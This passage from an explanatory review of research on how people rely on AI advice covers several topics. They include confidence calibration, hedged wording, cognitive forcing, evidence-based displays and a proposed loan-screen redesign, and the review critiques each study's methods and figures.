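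A calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so readers' average confidence in the trivia answers was at most about 80%. If they had given the same ratings to the unselected questions, they would have been at least 5 points underconfident. The digit and review experiments had the same selection problem. The problem doesn't affect the PaLM 2 result, because selection barely changed that model's accuracy.

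Readers were almost equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, so this is harder to blame on the error rate. Suppose someone could check only a fifth of the answers and chose those with the lowest confidence. If confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, using readers' ratings would catch about 25% of the mistakes on these questions, compared with 20% for a random check. Using the model's score would catch between 32% and 39%, depending on the model. The models' scores therefore contained information about likely mistakes that readers didn't get from the text.

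Few participants knew the subject, though knowing it might have helped them. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers.

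Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the text sounds more confident than the score, but tested neither. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that the model writes its explanation after the answer, so the most likely next words are ones that support it.

### Longer answers and doubtful wording

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the answer sounded ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and how long it was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

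Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Separation was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Each question appeared with every length of explanation while the model's answer stayed the same, so the differences in confidence came from the readers, who apparently took length as a sign of competence.

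The wording also changed readers' confidence, in the expected order. Tone may not be the only reason, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure, which changed the content too. In one example about two colliding carts, a short "not sure" explanation for the correct answer, A, ended with the statement that the correct answer was D, which would make any careful reader trust A less.

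The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its score. For GPT-3.5, they kept only readers' ratings of "not sure" answers when the score was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" answers when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" answers when it was higher. Readers' calibration error was 15.0 points, compared with 26.4 for the ordinary explanations, and separation rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Calibration improved less for the other two models.

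These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20.3 points and separation was 0.65, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

However, matching the wording to the score didn't make people's own answers more accurate. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to correct it. Numerical confidence displays also didn't improve accuracy in the census experiment, where the AI was more accurate than participants even when it was least confident.

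Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These results are rough. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Most of the weakest phrases also contain "maybe", so they express doubt twice. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, the task was a simulated trivia game without real model answers, so the figures measure how people read the phrases, not whether a model uses them at the right times.

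Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of expressing uncertainty in AI responses in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions with or without responses from a fictional search engine based on a language model. First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", lowered their confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. Expressions of uncertainty, particularly in the first person, also reduced over-reliance and made participants' answers more accurate.

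Hedged wording lowers users' confidence, but the gain in accuracy also depends on which answers the model hedges. For example, if users would get 60% of the hedged questions right on their own, hedging that makes them ignore the model lowers their accuracy when the model is right on 90% of those questions and raises it when the model is right on only 40%.

### Quiz teams and the clues they could check

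Skilled users who answer before seeing the model's text have more to compare it with. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with help from 16 AI agents. Other people had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice.

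The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two agents to trust would have been right 77.6% of the time. These teams did better than either people or AI alone, which is unusual for decisions with AI advice.

The question writers had made this more likely by looking for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. The design therefore partly determined how often the agents erred and how far their errors overlapped with the teams' errors. The players were also motivated experts who worked together, unlike most participants in online studies.

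Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with better decisions. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw such explanations, though Gor and colleagues don't specify whether this means 12 percentage points. Teams can check a cited clue against the question in front of them. In one case, an agent agreed with the team at 95% confidence and another disagreed at 80%. The team switched to the less confident agent's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the question.

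This result is observational because nobody randomly assigned explanations with and without clues. Questions with obvious clues may be easier for the AI to answer and for people to check, or better agents may cite more clues. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

They also measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. Ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted whether the AI was right with 76% accuracy, and ratings of how coherent its reasoning was, with 72%. Superficial features, such as quotation marks (70%) and overlapping words (63%), were better predictors of teams' choices. Only one feature, whether the explanation relied on evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both the AI's correctness and teams' choices.

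The agents' stated confidence didn't strongly predict when teams switched. When teams gave it as their reason for a choice, they were right only 52.3% of the time, though that figure comes from about 30 decisions at most. Different people had built the agents, so a higher number from one didn't mean that it was more likely to be right than another. For example, when asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

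The teams gave agreement as the reason for 54.8% of their choices, compared with 4.4% for explanations and 2.2% for confidence scores. When one agent made the same mistake as a team and the other agent was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Like the loan officer who is too sure of an answer she shares with the AI, the players seem to have treated agreement as independent confirmation.

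Gor and colleagues report two results that can't both be true of the same set of decisions. They say teams that followed agreement between agents were right every time, but also that when both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one in more than 10% of cases.

With practice, teams got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They had seen the agents succeed and fail in earlier rounds, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a single question has no such experience.

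### Talking to an assistant about a prediction

A language model can also explain another model's predictions. Researchers can then change the explanation without changing the predictions, which separates the effect of conversation from the AI's error rate. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did this with 306 people and ten loan decisions, on which the AI was right 70% of the time.

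Everyone used the two-step workflow. One group saw no explanation. A second used a dashboard to explore five types of explanation, including feature contributions and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chat assistant by choosing questions from a menu. A fourth could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which selected explanations and put them into words.

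| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

All three kinds of explanation made people follow the AI more often, but none significantly improved accuracy. People with explanations were much less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The GPT-4 group did worst at this, significantly worse than the dashboard group. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which attributes most influenced the AI's predictions, even though they spent the most time on the task.

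He and colleagues conclude that the language model amplified over-reliance. Their data support this when the GPT-4 chat is compared with the dashboard, but the difference between the GPT-4 chat and the scripted chat wasn't significant. It is therefore unclear how much of the effect comes from fluent writing and how much from having a conversation at all. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up they hadn't preregistered.

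The percentages also need some caution because each person saw only three wrong predictions, and the third row counts only those where the person's first answer was right. People without explanations switched in 31% of all disagreements, but the table implies that they switched in 35% of those where the AI was right and 43% of those where it was wrong. The overall rate should fall between the other two, unless the averages cover different people or the researchers counted people with no relevant cases as zero. Random assignment should have spread such people across the groups, so the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

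He et al. attribute the over-reliance to an illusion of explanatory depth. Consistent with this, people who felt they understood the AI, found the explanations useful or trusted the AI tended to over-rely on it. But the experiment didn't test whether people felt they understood more than they could explain.

A fifth group used a scripted assistant that compared the AI's reasoning with the three attributes the user had named as most important. The researchers hoped this would make people think more critically, but the group didn't differ significantly from the one using the ordinary scripted chat in trust or in how appropriately people relied on the AI.

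### Judging one's own work after a chatbot has helped

When a chatbot supplies the answer, reasons and wording, its user may find it hard to judge the quality of their joint work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues studied this using LSAT-style logic problems in two studies, of 246 and 452 people. According to Koch, participants who used a language model in the first study scored about 3 points above a normative baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

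These two figures alone don't show that the chatbot increased overconfidence, because people also overestimate themselves on hard problems without help. Showing an increase would require comparing the overestimate with AI to the overestimate without it. The first figure depends on how good the model was at logic problems, while the second depends on both the model and the user. A better model would raise people's scores, which would reduce the overestimate unless their self-ratings rose by as much.

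Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, flattened or disappeared when people used AI. Koch attributes this to AI making the scores of weak and strong users more similar. Suppose weak users score 8 alone, strong users score 16, and everyone guesses 14. The weak users overestimate by 6 and the strong users underestimate by 2. If AI brings their scores to 13 and 15 and everyone guesses 18, they overestimate by 5 and 3. The gap between the two groups' errors shrinks from 8 points to 2, although nobody has become better at judging their own work.

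Koch proposes that AI separates four things that usually go together: the quality of what people produce, their understanding, their self-assessment and their calibration. On this account, output improves quickly, understanding improves less, and people judge themselves by the output. Koch cites the effect of long explanations found by Steyvers and colleagues as support, but that study measured readers' confidence in the model's answers, not in their own understanding.

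*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* tested this more directly by asking people to plan events such as a camping trip or a work retreat. They rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan. The advice was a fixed GPT-4 text from which the researchers had secretly removed important steps.

In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they chose to see it for 81% of events. The odds of asking for advice were about 5 times as high when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a fifth as high when self-confidence was one standard deviation higher. This differs from Chong and colleagues' finding that self-confidence alone guided people's decisions.

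People who asked for GPT-4's advice wrote more complete plans. Their plans included 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined the advice. But only 15% of their plans included the step that the advice left out, compared with 30% of the other plans. More than half of the plans written with advice were very similar to GPT-4's text. Many people apparently copied the advice without asking what was missing, even though the best plan for each event would earn its writer $10.

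These people had chosen to ask for advice, so they may already have been worse or less interested planners. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see GPT-4's advice on two events or to work alone. The advice again made plans more complete (55.5% against 43.5%), but people who saw it included fewer of the steps it had left out (18% against 25%). GPT-4 also scored the plans and may have favoured text in its own style, but that can't easily explain why people with advice did worse on the missing steps.

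After seeing the advice, people became more confident in the AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with those who worked alone, even though the advice lacked three important steps. They may have noticed that it improved their plans but not that steps were missing.

The paper also concludes that seeing the advice boosted people's self-confidence, but the average effect was practically zero (p = .999). The claim is based on an interaction (p = .042), in which self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly in people who saw advice. The coefficients imply that advice raised later self-confidence by 0.11 standard deviations in people who had started one standard deviation below average, and lowered it by the same amount in people who had started one standard deviation above average.

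The advice also did not affect how confident people felt about planning a later event alone. In the income experiment, people's self-confidence stayed close to the AI's confidence after the AI was gone, but they had seen its stated confidence on 40 similar cases. Two plans for different kinds of events may be too little experience to have that effect.

People who correctly judge their assisted work can still misjudge how well they would do alone. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students, in which a tutor based on GPT-4 raised performance by 48% during practice. When the students later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never used it. A student who judged their ability from the practice results would have been overconfident in the exam.

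Self-confidence might also make people check a chatbot's work more carefully. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, which Koch also describes, those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating AI output more actively, while those with more trust in the AI reported less critical thinking. According to the discussion of the event-planning studies, their results differed from the survey's because self-confidence didn't predict whether people supplied the missing steps. But in the second study it did (p = .002). The relationship was similar with and without advice, so confident people may have known more about planning events rather than checked GPT-4's text more closely.

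## Interface designs meant to prevent unwarranted trust, and how they perform

Designers can change when the AI's advice appears, what users must do before they can accept it, and what the advice contains. These changes are mostly meant to stop people from following wrong predictions, but they can also make people reject right ones. A fair test measures both errors, how long people take to decide, and how much they dislike the design.

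### Asking for the user's answer first

The simplest change is from a one-step to a two-step workflow, in which the user answers before seeing the AI's prediction. Designers use this order to reduce over-reliance, because people who see the prediction first tend to anchor on it.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on whether people should see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. People who saw the AI's answer first decided faster and felt more confident, but they anchored on it more often. People who answered first followed fewer wrong predictions. One experiment found no significant difference in accuracy, although people who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answers.

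Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also cause under-reliance. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who made less use of an AI's advice after reading an X-ray on their own, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. If the AI is much better than the user, asking for the user's answer first will lead users to keep many wrong answers.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about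 ten.

A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photo could find the mistake.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs initially withheld both. In the first, people answered on their own and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message on the screen told them that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.

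| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | no advice | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had no AI still did much better than people who used these designs. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a design with a wait over one with a button.

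Forcing also left overall accuracy unchanged. Since a quarter of the AI's predictions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, which almost cancels out. Forcing is therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong, or where following a wrong prediction does more damage than rejecting a right one.

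Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait per application would add 50 minutes a day for an officer who handles 100 applications. Researchers often say that people dislike forcing, too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, describes the most effective designs as frustrating, complex or cumbersome for users.

The ratings only partly support the trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues report, in which more effective designs are less popular. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't trust or like them significantly less, or find the task harder. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from correlations, which show that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. This could be because effective designs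 are unpopular, or because people who notice an AI's mistakes like it less whichever design they use.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people with high need for cognition more. When the AI was wrong, these participants chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Among people with low need for cognition, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The benefit is unequal only when the measure includes choosing a replacement, which was harder and which few people in either group got right.

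### Thinking of the opposite, betting and feedback

Cognitive forcing makes people examine the AI's advice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) instead tried to correct people's confidence in their own judgments. In three studies, participants used eight facts about a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

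In the first study, 94 people judged 20 cases in two steps, with no attempt to calibrate their confidence. Ma and colleagues called a person's confidence "matched" if they were confident and right or doubtful and wrong. When people disagreed with the AI, their final answers were wrong more often if their confidence was mismatched. People with worse calibration also followed more wrong AI predictions (a correlation of 0.34) and rejected more right ones (0.40).

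This doesn't show that poor calibration causes poor reliance. People tend to keep answers they are sure of, so they will correct a mistake less often when they are confident in it. People who are bad at the task will also tend to make more errors of both kinds and have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers had to change people's calibration to find out whether improving it helps.

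They tried three ways of doing this in the second study, with 241 people who worked without AI:

| Design | What the user does | Calibration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite | Before rating confidence, names facts that favour the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Better than with no help | More mental effort; seems more complex |
| Betting | Before rating confidence, bets 0 to 10 coins on the answer | Not significantly better | Needs a budget for prizes |
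| Feedback | Practises on 20 cases and learns after each one whether the answer was right and the confidence matched | Better than with no help | An extra session; needs cases with known answers |

The feedback session ended with a summary of each user's accuracy and average confidence, and a chart comparing the two at different confidence levels. Users then did the main task without further feedback.

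All three groups were more accurate than people who had no help, perhaps because they thought harder. The people without help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the thinking and feedback groups did. Asking users whether they are overconfident is therefore a poor way to find out whose confidence needs correcting.

The rules of the bet may explain why it didn't work. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, a bet of *x* coins gains

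(2*p* − 1) × *x*

coins on average. This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so people who want the most coins should always bet all 10, whether they are 55% sure or 95% sure. They had no financial reason to tell these apart, and 10 coins were worth only five cents.

Paying people according to their Brier score encourages them to report their confidence truthfully, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) paid participants this way, with a bonus of up to £6, but didn't test whether the payment improved calibration.

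In the third study, Ma and colleagues tested feedback with an AI. They chose feedback because it had improved calibration without making the task more unpleasant. Of the 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session and 60 didn't. Everyone then judged 20 cases in two steps, with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence.

People who had received feedback were better calibrated, rejected fewer of the AI's correct predictions and made more accurate final decisions. The number of wrong predictions they followed was not significantly lower. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's.

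It is doubtful that the people who had the feedback session made better use of the AI's advice. They were already right 78% of the time before seeing it, which was better than the AI. Seeing it didn't significantly improve their answers. People who are better at the task already agree with more of the AI's correct predictions before seeing them, which lowers measured under-reliance. In the cases where people first disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final accuracy didn't differ significantly. The feedback session also gave people 20 extra practice cases with answers, so it may have worked mainly by teaching them to judge incomes.

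### Why the AI's confidence has to be calibrated too

Feedback reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, meaning it was high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong, and increased errors when it didn't. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend making sure the AI's confidence is calibrated before calibrating the user's.

This advice is sensible, but the study sorted the answers of a single, well-calibrated AI case by case, rather than comparing a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. In the mix of cases the researchers describe for their first study, the AI was right on 6 of the 10 cases where its confidence averaged 60%, and on 9 of the 10 where it averaged 90%. Its confidence still didn't match its correctness on 7 of the 20 cases, because 6 of the less confident answers were right and 1 of the confident answers was wrong. People who side with the more confident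 answer will do worse on such cases, but they should gain more on the others than they lose.

Choosing whichever answer comes with higher confidence becomes a mistake when the AI is miscalibrated, even for people who know their own accuracy. Suppose a loan officer is 70% sure of her answers and right 70% of the time, while the AI is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. When they disagree, she will be right 61% of the time. If the screen correctly gives the AI's confidence as 60%, she will keep her answer. If it shows 80%, she will switch to the AI's answer and be right in only 39% of the disagreements.

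### Questions from the AI and records of past performance

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs with 108 people, 18 for each design. Participants chose the better meal for someone with type 2 diabetes from each of 20 pairs. They first answered alone, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's choice and again after using one of the designs.

Their combined results show that people needed help judging when to trust the AI, because they switched to its answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, people gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases (46%) and corrected a wrong answer in 200 of 481 (42%).

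In one design, the AI asked users how parts of a meal would affect blood sugar. Chen and colleagues report that people then followed more of the AI's correct choices and fewer of its wrong ones. Another design showed a chart of how the user and the AI had performed on earlier questions. It had no significant effect on reliance, and people continued to follow the AI when it was wrong. A record of past performance doesn't show whether the AI's current answer is wrong.

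The evidence for the questions is weak. Chen and colleagues write in one passage that the questions improved the match between people's reliance and the AI's correctness, and in a later passage that they worsened it. The questions had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .302). Chen and colleagues also write that the questions lowered trust and made the system seem less complex, but their table shows those changes as effects of the performance chart. Even without these contradictions, 18 people per design would be too few to establish whether the questions help.

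### Interfaces that adapt to the user and the case

Interfaces that make users think hard about every case waste effort on the easy ones. In 2023, Ma and colleagues built an interface that estimates how likely the user and the AI each are to be right on each case. According to Kornowicz, it shows the AI's recommendation when the AI is more likely to be correct, and people who used it thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less.

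Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues called for something similar, models that predict which cases people find hard. But Ma and colleagues (2024) write that some users doubted the system's estimate of their ability, which made it less effective. They also worry that steering people's choices like this compromises their autonomy.

One of the designs that Chen and colleagues tested showed users a similar comparison by displaying the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own chance of being right, based on their earlier choices. People became more accurate (p = .004) and relied on the AI more appropriately. However, the estimate came from a language model whose instructions included the right answer to the current question. A real interface wouldn't have that answer, so its estimates would probably be worse.

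Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Dynamic Explanation Selection Towards Successful User-Decision Support with Explainable AI*, describe X-Selector, a system that chooses which explanations to show with an AI's forecast. It runs in a game in which people trade shares for 60 virtual days. Each day, the player enters an order, sees the forecast with some explanations, and enters a final order. For each of three outcomes (a rise, a fall or little change), X-Selector has one heatmap of the price chart and two sentences. It can show or hide each of these nine explanations, which gives 512 combinations. It predicts what the player would do after seeing each combination, then shows the one it expects to bring the order closest to a trading algorithm's recommendation.

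X-Selector uses explanations to influence whether people agree with the AI, an idea that Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues proposed after the digit and review experiments. It pushes people towards the AI's recommendation whether or not it is good, so it targets under-reliance. In a period when the AI's forecasts were right 75% of the time, the 39 people who used X-Selector generally did better than earlier groups who had seen either all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome. In a period when the forecasts were right 33% of the time, no better than chance, the 35 people who used it did worse than those who had seen all nine.

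These results are tentative. Fukuchi and Yamada report no significance tests, and both periods came from one company's share price. The system's predictions of what players would do correlated at only 0.43 with what the players did. Still, it makes sense that seeing reasons for every outcome would help most with a bad AI, since some of those reasons contradict its forecast.

Designers can also let users decide when to get help. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, hiding the suggestion and explanation behind a button worked about as well as the other forcing designs and required only a click. But overconfident people may not realise that they need help. In the study of event planning, more self-confident people were much less likely to ask for advice.

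### Evidence for and against in place of a recommendation

Most AI advisers recommend an answer and then explain why it is right, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Miller proposed an alternative, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may filter out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend an answer. Users choose which option to consider and ask for the evidence for and against it. Miller aims to stop people from fixating on the AI's answer and neglecting the alternatives.

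Le and colleagues calculate this evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a fact *x*, it is

weight = log(probability of *x* if *h* is true ÷ probability of *x* if *h* is false)

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 10% of borrowers who repay have a poor credit history, compared with 50% of those who don't repay. A poor history has a weight of ln(0.10 ÷ 0.50) = −1.6 for repayment. If an applicant with a poor history has an income that contributes +0.5 and a loan size that contributes −0.3, the total is −1.4. If half of all applicants repay and the three facts are independent, this applicant has a 20% chance of repaying.

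Le and colleagues suggest that people discount evidence they know to be irrelevant. If a loan officer discovers that the bad credit record belongs to someone else, she can set its weight to zero. The weights then add up to +0.2, or a 55% chance of repayment. An ordinary "reject" recommendation wouldn't show her how much the prediction depended on the mistake.

Anyone who adds up the weights can still work out the AI's hidden recommendation. If the model is wrong, its evidence will be misleading too. In a yes/no decision, evidence against repayment is also evidence for default, so the display contains much the same information as ordinary highlighting with bars in two colours. It adds more when there are at least three options.

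Le and colleagues asked people to judge from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The third group made the best decisions. Its answers matched fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than those of the group shown predictions, but also slightly fewer of the right ones. Written comments suggested that the evidence made people draw less on their own background knowledge, which would be a disadvantage for users who have relevant information that the model lacks.

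Kornowicz got a less encouraging result in a preregistered experiment. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. They worked alone, with a recommendation, with evidence for and against, with both, or with evidence they could open using two buttons. The version with buttons, which was closest to Miller's proposal, didn't significantly improve decisions, and participants engaged with the evidence only superficially.

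The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Kornowicz's task had only two possible outcomes and many more facts to read, and users had to ask for the evidence, while the house-price experiment showed it from the start. Four estimates per person are also a noisy measure of performance. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a version for skin-cancer images, where doctors have several diagnoses to compare and the approach may be more useful.

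### One loan screen, redesigned

The original screen, modelled on Cau and Spano's, shows the data for the invented applicant with a poor credit history next to the AI's recommendation to reject, its confidence, the model's overall accuracy and coloured bars. The loan officer can agree with one click.

The redesign starts before the officer sees this applicant, when the bank calibrates the AI's confidence against the outcomes of past loans, as Nizri and colleagues did. Without this step, siding with the more confident answer could make the officer's decisions worse, though none of the experiments tested feedback with a miscalibrated AI.

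She then practises on 20 past loans, rating her confidence and learning the outcome of each. In a study where people judged incomes, this kind of feedback made them more accurate and better calibrated. It hasn't been tested on experienced loan officers, and the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The bank also knows the outcomes of only the loans it granted, so the practice can't include the kinds of applicant it has always turned away.

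When the new application arrives, the screen shows only the applicant's data. The officer enters "accept" and a confidence of 70%. The meal experiment supports holding back the AI's advice, but its participants weren't lending professionals, and the radiologists who answered first made too little use of good advice. The screen therefore asks for a quick first impression. In the student dropout experiment, slower first answers were harder to give up but no more accurate. No one has tested whether asking for a quick answer would make officers more willing to change their minds.

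The screen then shows the AI's recommendation, "reject", with a confidence of 80%. It no longer shows the model's overall accuracy, because the calibrated confidence is more useful for this applicant. If the bank has enough records, it can adjust the AI's confidence based on the officer's own, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, though their experiment used a card game rather than loans.

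A list of evidence for and against repayment replaces the coloured bars, and the officer can cross out any item she knows is wrong. If she crosses out the credit history in the example above, the chance of repayment rises from 20% to 55%. This requires a model that adds up the separate contributions of each item. The recommendation stays visible because hiding it made people reject slightly more correct predictions in the house-price experiment and had no significant benefit in Kornowicz's experiment. None of these experiments tested a screen that lets users cross out evidence.

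If the officer had also said "reject", the screen wouldn't present the agreement as confirmation, because both answers are based on the same form. For large loans, it would prompt her to give the most likely reason their shared answer could be wrong, and suggest a new check, such as a call to the employer. Ma and colleagues found that thinking of the opposite improved calibration, but they tested it on people working without an AI. They also found it demanding for users, so the screen would use it only for large loans.

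After the outcome is known, the officer sees her first answer, the AI's answer and her final decision side by side. This is meant to keep her from blaming herself for the AI's mistakes, as people often did in the experiment by Chong and colleagues. No one has tested whether such a record still helps when she sees it years after the decision.

No experiment has combined these steps, and some may make others unnecessary. For example, an officer who has learned her limits in practice may not need to answer first. The bank could randomly assign officers to the old screen or the new one and count the wrong predictions they follow, the right ones they reject and the minutes they spend. It would need to use past applications whose outcomes it knows.
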